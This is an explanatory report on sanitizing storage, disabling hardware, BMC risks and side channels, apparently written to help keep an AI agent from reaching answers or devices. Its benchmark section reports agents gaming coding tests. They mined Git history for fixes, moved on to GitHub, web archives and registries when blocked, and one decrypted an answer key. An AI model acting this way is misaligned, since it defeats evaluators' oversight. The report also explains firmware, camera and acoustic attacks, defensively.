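Wei and colleagues found that government standards disagreed about how to erase flash memory. The main US guidance is now *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which NIST published in September 2025 as Revision 2 of Special Publication 800-88. NIST's glossary defines *sanitize* as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". So it makes little sense to call a drive sanitized without specifying whose effort, and with what equipment. NIST recognises three methods: Clear, Purge and Destroy.

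NIST's *clear* protects data against simple recovery attempts, meaning those made through "the same interface that is available to the user". It usually involves overwriting every location that the user can address. An agent in a sandbox is in much the same position as this user because it has no other interface. Clearing doesn't cover an agent that can alter the drive's firmware.

Purge protects against data recovery with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques and may leave the drive reusable. Connolly's article for Blancco, *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, quotes the new guidance as preferring Purge to Clear whenever possible. The guidance also discourages the old habit of overwriting a drive many times. For some kinds of storage, Clear doesn't need extra passes, and an organisation that wants more assurance should use Purge or Destroy.

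NIST's *destroy* method meets the same laboratory standard but leaves the storage unusable. According to SNIA, IEEE 2883, the technical standard to which NIST now refers readers for detailed methods, no longer accepts shredding because a 2 mm square of disk platter can hold a lot of recoverable data. It accepts melting and incineration. Strong magnets are unreliable for erasing flash storage. Wei and colleagues put seven flash chips through a machine that can thoroughly erase magnetic disks, and all the data survived.

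Revision 2 also separates verification, which checks that the erasure finished as expected, from validation, which assesses whether the result is good enough for the data in question. Jetico gives the example of someone who demagnetizes a solid-state drive. The machine completes its cycle, so the job passes verification, but it should fail validation because the data is still there.

For Clear and for Purge by software command, verification usually means checking the tool's reported status and looking for errors. According to Jetico, NIST no longer expects anyone to read back a sample of the drive afterwards unless their organisation requires it. The drive that reported success with all its data intact would have passed this check. Validation might have caught the problem, but only if someone had looked beyond the report, and opening the drive's file system would have been enough.

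However, Suhler (2024) explains in *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* that some erasure methods leave a drive's error-correction codes invalid, so any attempt to read the drive fails. The standard for NVMe, the type of solid-state drive in most new laptops, has added a mode that returns data despite these errors. This partly answers Wei and colleagues' complaint that drives needed erase commands people could verify, but the drive's firmware still supplies the data for the check. In a later talk, Suhler (2025) listed customers' remaining worries, including firmware bugs and attackers who might have compromised the firmware. Suhler noted that customers who don't trust the process may decide to destroy the drive.

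The laptop's owner could do that too, if the answers were important enough, and give the agent a new drive.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erase avoids having to find every copy. The drive uses a key stored inside it to encrypt all data before writing it to the chips. To erase the data, the firmware destroys the key. The stale copies remain, but they are unreadable without the key. NIST's *CE* classes this as a form of Purge. One of the drives that Wei and colleagues tested completed it in less than a second.

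Erasing the encryption key works only if the drive encrypted the data from the beginning. If the owner saved the answer file before turning on encryption, an unencrypted copy may remain on a page that the map no longer points to. The key must also have been random, or an attacker could guess it.

Every usable copy of the key must also be destroyed. Companies often keep backup keys in case an employee forgets a password, and anyone with a backup key can undo the erasure. In Revision 2, NIST added guidance on when an organisation that manages its keys outside the drive may rely on cryptographic erase. Encryption done by the operating system has a further weakness, because its key is in the computer's memory while the disk is unlocked.

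Copies of the key can survive inside the drive too. Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel reported in 2018 that one Samsung model kept its key in flash memory managed by a translation layer, so replacing the key could leave the old one behind. On several other drives, they found that the user's password didn't protect the key, so anyone who had the drive and could alter its firmware could read the data without the password.

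Wei and colleagues had warned about this kind of problem. Because they had found bugs in ordinary erase commands, they thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that manufacturers would erase keys properly. Taking the drive apart doesn't show whether the key was erased, because encrypted data looks the same on the chips whether or not a copy of the key survives. They preferred a method called SAFE, which destroys the key and then erases every block, so that an inspector can at least confirm that the blocks are empty.

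While an encrypted drive is unlocked, it decrypts data for any program with permission to read it, so encryption wouldn't stop an agent with that permission from reading the answer file. To erase only the answers, the owner would have to encrypt them with a separate key from the start and destroy that key before the agent runs.

### Did AI break the ciphers that drives use?

Cryptographic erase also depends on the cipher, since someone who could break it wouldn't need the key. Most encrypted drives use AES, the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts with the same key. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new attack on a reduced version of AES, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview.

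AES scrambles data by repeating a similar set of operations for 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length. The new attack works on a version with fewer rounds. Cryptographers study such versions to measure the full cipher's safety margin, so the attack is relevant to AES, but it doesn't break the full version that drives use. Anthropic said its findings didn't affect any system in use at the time. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the AES result as a subtle speedup. The other attack Anthropic reported was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which drives don't use to encrypt data.

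In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies recommended moving faster to post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Those standards replace public-key methods, which computers use to agree on keys and to sign messages. They don't replace AES, which is used to encrypt data on drives. The remedy therefore suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key cryptography and don't affect drive encryption, though this is an inference.

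The December findings could still matter for a drive whose backup key is protected by a public-key method. Connolly also notes that Revision 2 urges caution in using cryptographic erase for data that will stay sensitive for a long time, because future computers, including quantum computers, might make it insufficient. Someone who copies the encrypted data today can keep it until such computers exist. Quantum computers are less of a concern for the answer file, which only has to stay secret until the agent finishes its task.

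## Have AI agents found material that was meant to be removed?

AI agents have found material that was meant to be removed, and the best-documented cases come from coding tests. In these tests, a tester restores a software project to a version from before a bug was fixed, then asks an agent to fix the bug. In several widely used tests, the project's history still contained the later fix, and agents found it. The version-control software that held the fix is designed to keep old versions, so the agents didn't need to search the disk's free sectors for remnants.

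### Software that keeps what people delete

Programmers usually keep a project's files in a repository, where a version-control program, most often Git, records changes to them. When a programmer asks it to, Git saves a snapshot of the whole project, called a commit, and notes which commit came before it. Branches and tags are names that point to particular commits. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that deleting a branch or going back to an older commit only changes which commits the names lead to. The later commits stay in storage until Git clears out the ones that nothing leads to, which by default it does only after a grace period.

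Git also keeps a log of which commits its names used to point to. According to the official Git book, Git "silently records" the user's position every time it changes. Commits in this log count as still in use, so routine cleanup doesn't delete them, which helps programmers recover work they discarded by mistake.

According to GitHub's help page *removing sensitive data from a repository*, old commits may survive after a repository's owner rewrites its history to remove them. They can remain in other people's copies, in GitHub's cached pages and in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project.

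Container images keep deleted files for a different reason. An image is the package of files from which a container starts, and it consists of layers, each recording files added, changed or deleted. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* explains that a layer never changes once it exists, which lets many images share it. When a container starts, the host stacks the layers and gives the container the combined files. If one layer adds an answer file and the next deletes it, the file is missing from the combined files but still exists in the earlier layer, as Docker's *Image Deep-Dive and Best Practices* points out.

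An agent inside the container normally sees only the combined view of the layers. The layers are stored in separate directories on the host, so the agent would need access to the host, or its own copy of the image, to read the deleted file. A Git history offers less protection because it is usually in a folder inside the project, where an agent with ordinary user rights can read it with the same Git program it uses for its work.

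### Fixes left in coding tests

SWE-bench is a set of coding tasks drawn from real bug reports on GitHub. The agent gets the bug report and the project as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its solution works. SWE-bench's developers had tried to remove the record of later changes to each project, but their code missed some of it. In 2025 Jacob Kahn reported that agents could find the fixes in what remained, and the developers then repaired the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same flaw later turned up in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

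*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found the flaw. During a training run, a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the public ranking, but its results on other tests hadn't improved in the same way. The model had been finding the fixes in the stored history. After Poolside cleaned the history, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and package registries, where programmers download ready-made code.

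Fixes also survived outside project histories. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that copied working code from files left over from building the project and from a second source folder. The developers had to remove both, along with installed copies of the project and the parts of the history that revealed fixes.

Alibaba's Qwen team removed the later history before training by deleting branches, tags and the links from each project to its online source, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). In the later stages of training, agents still tried to restore those links or download the history again. The team kept the network open because agents needed it to install software and read documentation. It then added a rule that blocked any command combining the project's online address with a network tool, and told the agent why. The team later read through the agents' attempts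 and found that the rule had effectively ended the behaviour. By the test for removals, the rule is an obstacle, because it blocks only the kinds of command that the team anticipated.

Anthropic reports that Claude models have similarly examined stored history to find the answers to a coding test. In another case, a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic doesn't say how often either happened or how the model got the decryption key.

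### How often did agents retrieve the fix?

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tried to measure this in 2026. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI auditor that reviewed 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 on its "Max" setting. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of the successful solutions.

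In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the fix online and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the stored history. Cursor used copies of the tasks made before the developers repaired the history, so the 9% resulted from a flaw that newer copies shouldn't have.

Sometimes the sandbox contained a clue that a fix existed. In a task from a related test, SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The installed copy of jq was newer than the bug and worked properly. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug, and went looking for the fix.

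Cursor then reran the tests with both routes closed. It replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked network access except to approved package registries. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point. Because Cursor closed both routes at the same time, the scores don't show how much each contributed.

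The change may also have blocked some legitimate help, such as online documentation, so losing access to answers may not explain the whole drop. On the other hand, Cursor left some package registries open, and Poolside's agents had searched package registries for fixes.

Even so, the drop is much smaller than you might expect from the 63% figure. If the audited attempts are the ones behind the 87.1% score, Opus 4.8 retrieved about 400 fixes, but it solved only about 100 fewer tasks with both routes closed. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern with another leading model, which copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. So an agent that retrieves an answer may well have been able to solve the task without it.

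Some of the lost passes were probably due to flawed tests. When Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, they repaired or discarded 480. In 141 cases, the main problem was that the hidden tests required something the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular name or file. An agent could fix the bug properly and still fail such a test, while a copy of the original fix would pass.

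### Do these cases show skill at recovering data?

These cases show persistence in searching more than skill at recovery. The fixes were in ordinary storage or on public websites, and agents reached them with everyday programming tools and no administrator rights. This is far easier than recovering an overwritten file, or even rebuilding a large deleted program.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three openly available models on two benchmarks after purging later commits from the local history. With the network blocked, one model searched that history for a fix in 60.9% of its attempts on one benchmark, but none of the three models found a fix there in any version of the experiment.

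Gui got a similar result with 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including Linux. The sandbox had no network access, and the projects' history contained no later commits. Nearly every model searched anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably taking a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere. It looked through the project's history, tried the network and searched the rest of the disk before working out its own plan.

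Gui thinks this searching is a shortcut models learned in training, because many training tasks reward a passing solution and accidentally contain the answer. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment that fits this explanation, in which a model trained on uncleaned tasks tended to earn its reward by looking up later commits. Because an agent with this habit is trying to pass a test, these cases are weak evidence of how hard an agent would search for confidential data that didn't affect its score.

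Instructions also affect how often agents do this. Ludwig and colleagues told agents to write their own solution and listed the sources they mustn't use. The share of attempts in which agents looked for an outside answer or reproduced one from memory fell from 55.5–91.0% to 0.9–14.2%. Poolside tried a shorter instruction on a model that was especially prone to this behaviour, which reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

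The evidence on Claude Opus 4.8 conflicts. Gui saw no attempts by the model to find the answer and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Cursor's audit found that the same model retrieved fixes in most of its successful solutions. The tasks and prompts were different, and Cursor's agents had a working network connection. Jain notes that attempts became more common when Cursor told a model to keep working. Gui's conclusion therefore seems too strong, and the absence of attempts in one sandbox is weak evidence about another.

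All these rates also depend on what counts as cheating. Gui treats listing a project's full history as normal engineering, even if it reveals a later fix, but Ludwig and colleagues told their AI judges to count listing the full history as an attempt to cheat.

Even with a fixed definition, an AI judge can misread an attempt. Ludwig and colleagues checked their panel of three AI judges against human reviewers on 400 attempts by one model. The panel and the reviewers agreed 87.8% of the time on whether the agent had tried to get an outside answer, and 82.3% on whether it had succeeded. When the network was blocked and the agent had no instruction against cheating, agreement on whether it had succeeded fell to 70%. One reason is that it's hard to tell whether an agent remembered a fix or reinvented it. Cursor's auditor could more easily recognise when an agent downloaded a fix and copied it,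 but Jain doesn't compare the auditor's judgments with those of human reviewers, so the 63% has an unknown margin of error.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by placing forbidden material in a known folder and recording whether the agent opens it, so every recorded case is real. But it misses agents that cheat in other ways, so its rates are minimums.

### Removing an answer or never supplying it

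The cleaned tests show that removal can work, but only if the tester finds every copy. Several teams learned where the copies were only by watching agents use them. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the official versions of all four agent benchmarks that Poolside used exposed answers through their history or through web searches. These were established tests whose designers had strong reasons to keep the answers hidden.

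Replacing the Git history, as Cursor did, comes closer to never supplying the answer. A tester who starts with the current files and adds only what the task needs has fewer things to check than one who starts with the whole repository and has to think of every place Git might have kept the answer. The owner of the laptop can do the same by leaving out the version history when copying the task's files, and by building any container image from files that never included the answers.

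Removing a project's whole history has a drawback, because programmers consult it for good reasons, such as finding out why somebody wrote a piece of code in a certain way. Jain accepts that some tests should include the history for that reason. Testers can keep the history up to the starting point and delete everything after it, as Ludwig and colleagues did, but then they have to trust that the deletion was complete.

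Neither approach affects copies of the answer on the web. Dan and colleagues blocked access to these by letting the sandbox connect only to the model. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 had downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of 642 attempts, and the restriction prevented all of these downloads.

Blocking the network couldn't remove what a model had memorised in training. Ludwig and colleagues' judges found that, with the network blocked, one model successfully used remembered code in 33.9% of its attempts on public bugs. The figure is rough, because judges and humans agreed least in that condition. Only an answer that was never public is safe from this kind of recall. Cursor prefers tests built from private code, partly because agents can then keep the tools they would have in ordinary work.

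## Is a disabled component really off?

The laptop's owner can easily find the wireless chip and the microphone, but it is harder to tell whether they are off, because a disabled part usually looks the same as a working one. "Disabled" also covers several different measures. The table starts with the ones that software can reverse most easily and ends with two that only a person can reverse.

| How the owner disables the device | What could turn it back on |
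|---|---|
| Changing an operating-system setting | Any program with permission to change it back |
| Deleting the driver | A new driver, if the agent has the rights to install one |
| Changing a firmware setting | Anything that can change the setting or replace the firmware |
| Blowing a fuse in the chip | Nothing, if fixed circuitry obeys the fuse; possibly new firmware, if firmware reads it |
| Opening a switch that breaks the circuit | A person at the machine |
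| Taking the part out | A person with a replacement part |

The firmware setting in the third row is usually in a menu that the owner can open as the computer starts. A device switched off there may not appear in the operating system. But the setting is stored in rewritable memory, so how secure it is depends on what can write to that memory.

A fuse in a chip is a setting that the manufacturer can change once and nobody can change back. Another part of the chip has to read the fuse and keep the component off. If firmware does that job, different firmware might ignore the fuse.

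Switches can also be misleading, because two that look the same from the outside may work differently. Some disconnect the wire that carries power or data, while others only signal the firmware to turn the device off.

### The camera light

The webcam light on older Macs was a hardware protection that turned out to depend on firmware. A circuit was meant to turn on the light whenever the built-in camera was recording. In online forums, several people who used malware to spy on others through webcams concluded that nobody could disable the light because it was part of the hardware. Brocker and Checkoway (2014) disproved this in *iSeeYou* by writing a program that recorded video with the light off and didn't need administrator rights.

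The circuit worked as designed. It linked the light to a signal that normally put the image sensor on standby, so the sensor couldn't send pictures while the light was off. But the camera's firmware could change how the sensor responded to that signal, and an ordinary program could replace the firmware.

This was a serious flaw because people relied on the light. Brocker and Checkoway describe an American school district whose officials captured more than 30,000 images through the webcams of laptops it had given to students. The first sign was the light coming on briefly.

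The researchers' finding covers only the first generation of Apple's built-in cameras, which Apple used until roughly 2008. Other cameras have had similar problems. *Lights Out* (2024), a conference talk, showed that software could turn off the webcam light on a few classic ThinkPad laptops while the camera kept recording. In 2025, SecurityWeek reported that some Lenovo webcams accepted new firmware without checking who had made it. An altered webcam could reinfect its computer even after the owner had wiped it and reinstalled the operating system.

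Brocker and Checkoway also used an altered camera to escape a virtual machine and run commands on the host. This worked only if the user had connected the camera to the virtual machine, because virtual machine software doesn't normally connect it by default. A developer who gives a sandbox a real USB device is therefore trusting the device's firmware as well as the hypervisor.

The researchers compared four defences:

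- New firmware that refused later changes would not have worked, because the camera's chip accepted replacement firmware in a way that the existing firmware couldn't block.
- Apple's sandbox for apps would have stopped some programs, but a program has to opt into it, and malware is unlikely to.
- An addition to the kernel, which the researchers wrote and released, blocked every attempt by ordinary programs. A program with root could get around it.
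- Different hardware would have stopped even a program with root, but it wasn't a practical fix for cameras that people already owned.

In one of the researchers' hardware designs, the same control line powers the camera's image sensor and turns on its light. When the light is off, the sensor has no power, so changing the firmware can't produce a picture. The researchers also recommended storing the firmware on the camera, using a chip that can reject unwanted replacement firmware, and checking a cryptographic signature before any update. As a second line of defence, they wanted the operating system to require administrator rights for updates.

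Apple's 2026 MacBook Neo has no separate camera light. Instead, software shows a green dot on the screen. According to Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light*, the design is meant to stop "any untrusted software", even with root or kernel privileges, from using the camera without showing the dot. The developer Guilherme Rambo, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026), explains that the code behind the dot runs in an isolated part of the chip, separate from the main kernel. He calls it "almost as secure" as a hardware light.

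"Almost" seems right, because an agent with root in macOS shouldn't be able to hide the dot, but this depends on Apple's software in the isolated part having no serious flaws. A light of either kind only warns people that the camera is on, so an agent could still record in an empty room.

### Recording without a microphone

Removing a microphone may not remove the ability to record, because headphones can do the same job. Headphones and many microphones both contain a thin membrane attached to a coil of wire in a magnetic field. Headphones produce sound when an electric current moves the membrane, but sound that moves the membrane also produces a current, as it does in a microphone. Headphones therefore work as a crude microphone if the computer treats their socket as an input.

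*SPEAKE(a)R* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that the audio chips in most PCs of the time let software change a socket from output to input. This feature is part of Intel's standard for audio hardware, though few people knew about it.

To test how well the headphones recorded speech, the researchers played standard English sentences loudly through computer speakers and recorded them from up to nine metres away, with the headphones and with an ordinary microphone. On a measure of distortion that partly tracks how intelligible speech is, the microphone's score at nine metres fell between the headphones' scores at three and five metres. The headphones lost much of the sound above about 1,500 hertz. The researchers concluded that headphones could record reasonably intelligible speech from a few metres away.

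That conclusion rests on calculated scores rather than listening tests, but the headphones and the microphone did about equally well on one of those scores. Still, the headphones recorded useful audio on a computer with no microphone.

The method doesn't work with most modern loudspeakers, because they contain an amplifier that passes the signal in only one direction. American security guidance from 1995 warned that loudspeakers in intercom and public address systems could act as microphones, and suggested amplifiers as protection. Headphones usually have no amplifier, so they remain the main concern.

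Guri and colleagues also compared ways to prevent this kind of recording. A driver could refuse to switch a socket from output to input, but they noted that other software could tamper with the driver. Turning off the audio chip from the computer's firmware keeps malware in the operating system from reaching it, but also disables all other sound. They described removing headphones and speakers as "hermetic protection". So if the laptop's owner takes out the microphone but leaves headphones plugged in, the agent may still be able to record, provided it has enough control over the audio hardware.

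### What Apple claims for its microphone disconnect

Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes a circuit in the company's laptops that disconnects the microphone when someone closes the lid. One or more sensors detect the closed lid from a physical property, such as the angle of the hinge, and send a signal through simple circuitry that nobody can reprogram. After a delay of up to half a second, this circuitry cuts either the data lines between the microphone and the main chip or another line the microphone needs to work, such as the one carrying its clock signal.

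Some lid sensors need calibration, and a miscalibrated one might never register a closed lid. Apple calibrates these sensors during production and then permanently locks the sensitive settings in hardware. The lock serves the same purpose as a blown fuse, though Apple doesn't say whether it uses one.

Apple says the microphone disconnect in its laptops is "designed to prevent any software" from using the microphone while the lid is closed, including software with root or kernel privileges and the firmware on Apple's own chips. The claim covers every Mac laptop with Apple's own processors and most older ones with its T2 security chip. A few of the earliest T2 laptops have a disconnect that doesn't work by hardware alone, and Apple doesn't make the same claim for them. iPads from 2020 onwards have a similar disconnect that works when a compatible case is attached and closed.

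The disconnect does nothing when the lid is open. It also doesn't cover a separate microphone or headphones that someone plugs in. Apple leaves the camera connected because a closed lid completely blocks its view.

An earlier version of Apple's guide, quoted by Gruber (2020), said more definitely that the disconnect "prevents any software" from using the microphone, without the words "designed to". The new wording describes what Apple intended, not what an independent test confirmed, though it isn't evidence that anyone has found a flaw. If the circuit works as Apple describes, it physically prevents software from using the built-in microphone while the lid is closed. The camera that Brocker and Checkoway studied also had a circuit, but firmware could change what the circuit's signal did. Apple says that no firmware can do this to its microphone disconnect.

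### The computer inside a server

Agents often run on servers in data centres, and a computer inside a server can keep running when the server is off. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff monitor, restart and reconfigure the server remotely. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, says these controllers work separately from the server's operating system and firmware, "even when the system is shut down".

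*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes the controller as a separate machine with its own processor, memory and operating system. It starts when the server receives mains power, before the server starts, and keeps running after the server shuts down, stopping only when the mains power is cut.

A server that is shut down isn't necessarily disconnected. Its management controller may have its own network port or share the server's cable, so an empty management port doesn't show that the controller is offline. Turning off networking in the server's operating system doesn't turn off the controller's connection either.

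NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that someone with access to a server's baseboard management controller can change the server's start-up settings and control how it boots. If the owner has disabled a device only in those firmware settings, that person may be able to enable it again.

This matters more because controllers are not always secure. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used package of controller firmware and developed working attacks for nine of them. They reported the flaws to the supplier, American Megatrends (AMI). In June 2025, CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's controller software to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. Eclypsium, the company that discovered that flaw, says in *A Historic First* that it was the first management controller vulnerability on the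 list.

In 2026, *Lights Out BMC Research*, from runZero, the security company that Moore runs, reported new vulnerabilities affecting eight controller products or makers, including Dell, HPE and Supermicro. Moore also scanned the public internet and counted 83,659 management controllers that responded, excluding probable decoys. Their owners presumably didn't intend to make them reachable by strangers.

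AI servers have these controllers too. *Security*, part of NVIDIA's manual for its DGX B200 server, recommends connecting the management port to a dedicated network behind a firewall. The deployment guide for the DGX B200 uses NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, and some BlueField cards have their own management controller, so one server may contain several.

An agent confined to a virtual machine should have no access to any of them. The separate network limits what the agent could reach if that confinement failed, and who else could reach the server from outside. NSA (2023) guidance, issued jointly with CISA, also recommends strong passwords, regular updates, checks on the controller's integrity and a virtual network for management traffic. These are sensible precautions for a controller that has to stay on, but network equipment enforces a virtual network through its settings, so someone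 who can change those settings can remove it.

Laptops don't usually have a baseboard management controller, but some business laptops have Intel's Active Management Technology, which also runs on a processor separate from the main one. Unplugging a laptop doesn't cut its power, because it has a battery.

### What should an inspector look for?

An inspector shouldn't rely on the computer's own list of devices. The list shows what the operating system can find, and a device can be missing from it while still having power. A dark camera light doesn't prove the camera is off either, unless the inspector knows exactly what controls the light.

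The inspector would have to open the case and compare its contents with the manufacturer's parts list to confirm that a part has been removed. A laptop may have several microphones, and one chip often handles both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The inspector should also look for substitutes, such as headphones or a USB microphone.

To accept a switch, the inspector would need to see that it interrupts the power or data line itself. The inspector can find the line on a circuit diagram, then measure it while the computer is running to check that the switch cuts it. For Apple's disconnect, measuring the microphone's power could be misleading, because the circuit may cut the data or clock line and leave the power on.

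A fuse is too small to inspect by eye, so the inspector would need the manufacturer's documentation on what reads it and whether any firmware can override it. Trying to turn the device on with full administrator rights is a useful extra test, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that it can't be turned on, since the people on those forums also failed to turn off the camera light when it was possible to do so.

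If a firmware setting disables a component, the inspector would need to know everything that can change that setting, including any management controller, and whether the device rejects unsigned firmware. Even with good answers, the setting makes the component harder to turn back on but doesn't physically prevent it. An operating-system setting or a missing driver isn't evidence that a component is off.

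To confirm that a server is off, the inspector should see every power cable unplugged, since many servers have more than one power supply. If the server has to keep running, its controller will run too, and the inspector can only check that the controller has no connection to the outside. This requires checking every network cable, not only the one in the management port, and looking for wireless parts. Other parts can still give off signals they weren't built to send, and blocking those may require shielding.

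The inspector would then need to seal the case and the unused sockets, because a later visitor could plug in a cable or headphones within seconds.

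## What do computers give away without anyone intending it?

A laptop with no cables attached still gives off radio waves, sound and heat while it works. These unintended signals, called side channels, can reveal what is on the screen, which keys someone is pressing or what the processor is calculating. An eavesdropper needs only a suitable receiver within range and a way to interpret the signal.

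### Where the signals come from

Computers represent data as voltages that switch between levels, often billions of times a second. Each switch changes the current in a wire, which creates a changing electromagnetic field, part of which travels away as radio waves. Radio transmitters use the same effect, with an antenna that makes the waves strong. In a computer, a video cable or a metal track on a circuit board can act as a weak antenna. The current changes with the data, so the radio waves do too.

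A processor's power use also varies with its work, because its transistors draw much of their current when they switch. A processor multiplying large numbers draws more than an idle one. The difference can be many watts, so anyone who can measure the current gets a rough picture of what the processor is doing.

These changes in power use also make sound. A circuit called a voltage regulator keeps the processor's voltage steady as its demand for current changes. The changing currents put small forces on the regulator's coils and capacitors, making them vibrate, sometimes with an audible faint whine. Typing makes sound too, and each key sounds slightly different from its neighbours because it sits at a different place on a slightly flexible board.

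Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, also lists magnetic fields, light, vibration through the ground and signals that travel along wires.

### From cipher machines to screens

Engineers discovered the problem during the Second World War. According to Interference Technology's *National Security Agency Declassifies Report on TEMPEST*, a researcher at Bell noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked whenever an encrypting machine encrypted a letter. The spikes revealed the original message. The US military was sceptical and challenged Bell to prove that the spikes mattered. Bell's engineers listened to an Army cryptography centre in New York from across the street, about 24 metres away, and recovered roughly 75% of the centre's text.

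Bell built a shielded version of the machine, but the Army found it too expensive and hard to maintain. Instead, it told commanders to keep eavesdroppers out of a controlled zone about 30 metres across around their communications centres. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the problem and read the original text from about 400 metres along the line carrying the encrypted messages. A redesigned machine from 1956 ran at lower voltages and radiated much less. However, many users needed a stronger signal to drive distant teleprinters, so later machines let them turn it back up.

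The National Security Agency gave the problem the code name TEMPEST, which now also covers the official methods of protecting against it. The agency's history of the discovery, written in 1972, stayed secret for about 35 years.

Most people outside government learned from van Eck's 1985 paper, *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, that radiation from a monitor could reveal what was on its screen. Many countries already limited radiation from electronic equipment by law, but only to protect radio and television reception. The monitors of the time drew their pictures line by line, as televisions did, and leaked signals that a television could display. Van Eck, an engineer at a Dutch telecommunications laboratory, used an ordinary television set and about $15 of extra parts to reconstruct the contents of a real system's screen from hundreds of metres away.

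Van Eck also demonstrated this on the BBC. Two decades later, Markus Kuhn wrote in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006) that there were still few published cases of an attacker gaining anything practical from such signals. Successful attackers usually keep quiet, but the small number of cases is some evidence that other ways of stealing information are easier.

### Newer screens and AI hardware

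Digital video is harder to read than the signals van Eck used. In an older analogue cable, the voltage follows the brightness of the picture. HDMI, the usual connection for modern monitors, turns each eight-bit colour value into a ten-bit code, so two similar colours can produce quite different signals. It also sends each signal down two wires with opposite voltages, whose fields would cancel if the wires matched perfectly. In practice the two signals are slightly out of step, so some of the field escapes.

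Fernández, Martínez and colleagues used a neural network to turn this leakage back into a picture (*Deep-TEMPEST*, 2024). They placed an antenna fairly close to the cable and connected it to an amplifier and a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver that leaves most of the processing to a computer. With earlier tools, text-recognition software misread about 92% of the characters in the recovered images. The neural network reduced this to 35%, and to 30% when the researchers added simulated signals to its training. A person could probably guess many of the remaining letters from context. But in one example where the monitor used a resolution new to the network, the error rate was 50%.

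Hyeda, Cardoso and colleagues reported reading a screen through a masonry wall (*Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter-Ballot Linking*, September 2026). They displayed Brazil's official voting interface on ordinary monitors and put a television antenna about 45 cm away, on the other side of the wall. A software-defined radio produced a live picture clear enough to show the chosen candidate's number. The digits are large, so this is easier than reading a page of text. The team hasn't tested an official voting machine, and newer models must meet electromagnetic protection requirements.

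These distances are much shorter than van Eck's. But neither team was looking for the maximum range, so the comparison doesn't show how much less signal modern screens leak.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a language model's output and its users' prompts from the electromagnetic signals of the small device running it. The attacker only has to be near the device. People often run models on their own devices to keep their data private, but this attack works even if the device sends no data elsewhere.

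Earlier attacks on the graphics processors that run larger models required placing a probe right next to the chip and sometimes removing the heatsink. *Kraken* (2026) studies what an attacker could learn from radiation measured farther away. The attacker tries to identify the model and then extract the extra weights that a developer added to adapt it. *Kraken* assumes the attacker already has the original model, which makes the task easier than stealing a whole model.

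### Recovering a key from the sound of a laptop

The best-known acoustic attack recovered a 4,096-bit encryption key from a laptop's whine in about an hour. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) describe the attack, which targeted the popular encryption program GnuPG, in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*.

A microphone is far too slow to pick up individual processor operations. The researchers therefore sent the laptop specially prepared encrypted messages. When GnuPG decrypted one, a single secret bit affected a step that the program repeated thousands of times, so the resulting change in sound lasted long enough to record. The researchers then prepared another message for the next bit.

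The attack needed no malicious software, but it did need the laptop to decrypt the attacker's messages. A popular email add-on did this automatically for new mail under certain settings.

The range depended on the equipment:

- A mobile phone worked from 30 cm.
- A sensitive laboratory microphone worked from 1 metre.
- The same kind of microphone in a $40 plastic dish worked from 4 metres.

These results came from particular laptops, and the signal varied a lot between machines. Older computers tended to leak more useful sound. To check that the microphone was picking up sound and not radio interference, the researchers put a sheet of cork in front of it, which almost eliminated the signal. On one old desktop computer, cooling a single capacitor with freezing spray changed the sound, which suggested that the voltage regulator was the source.

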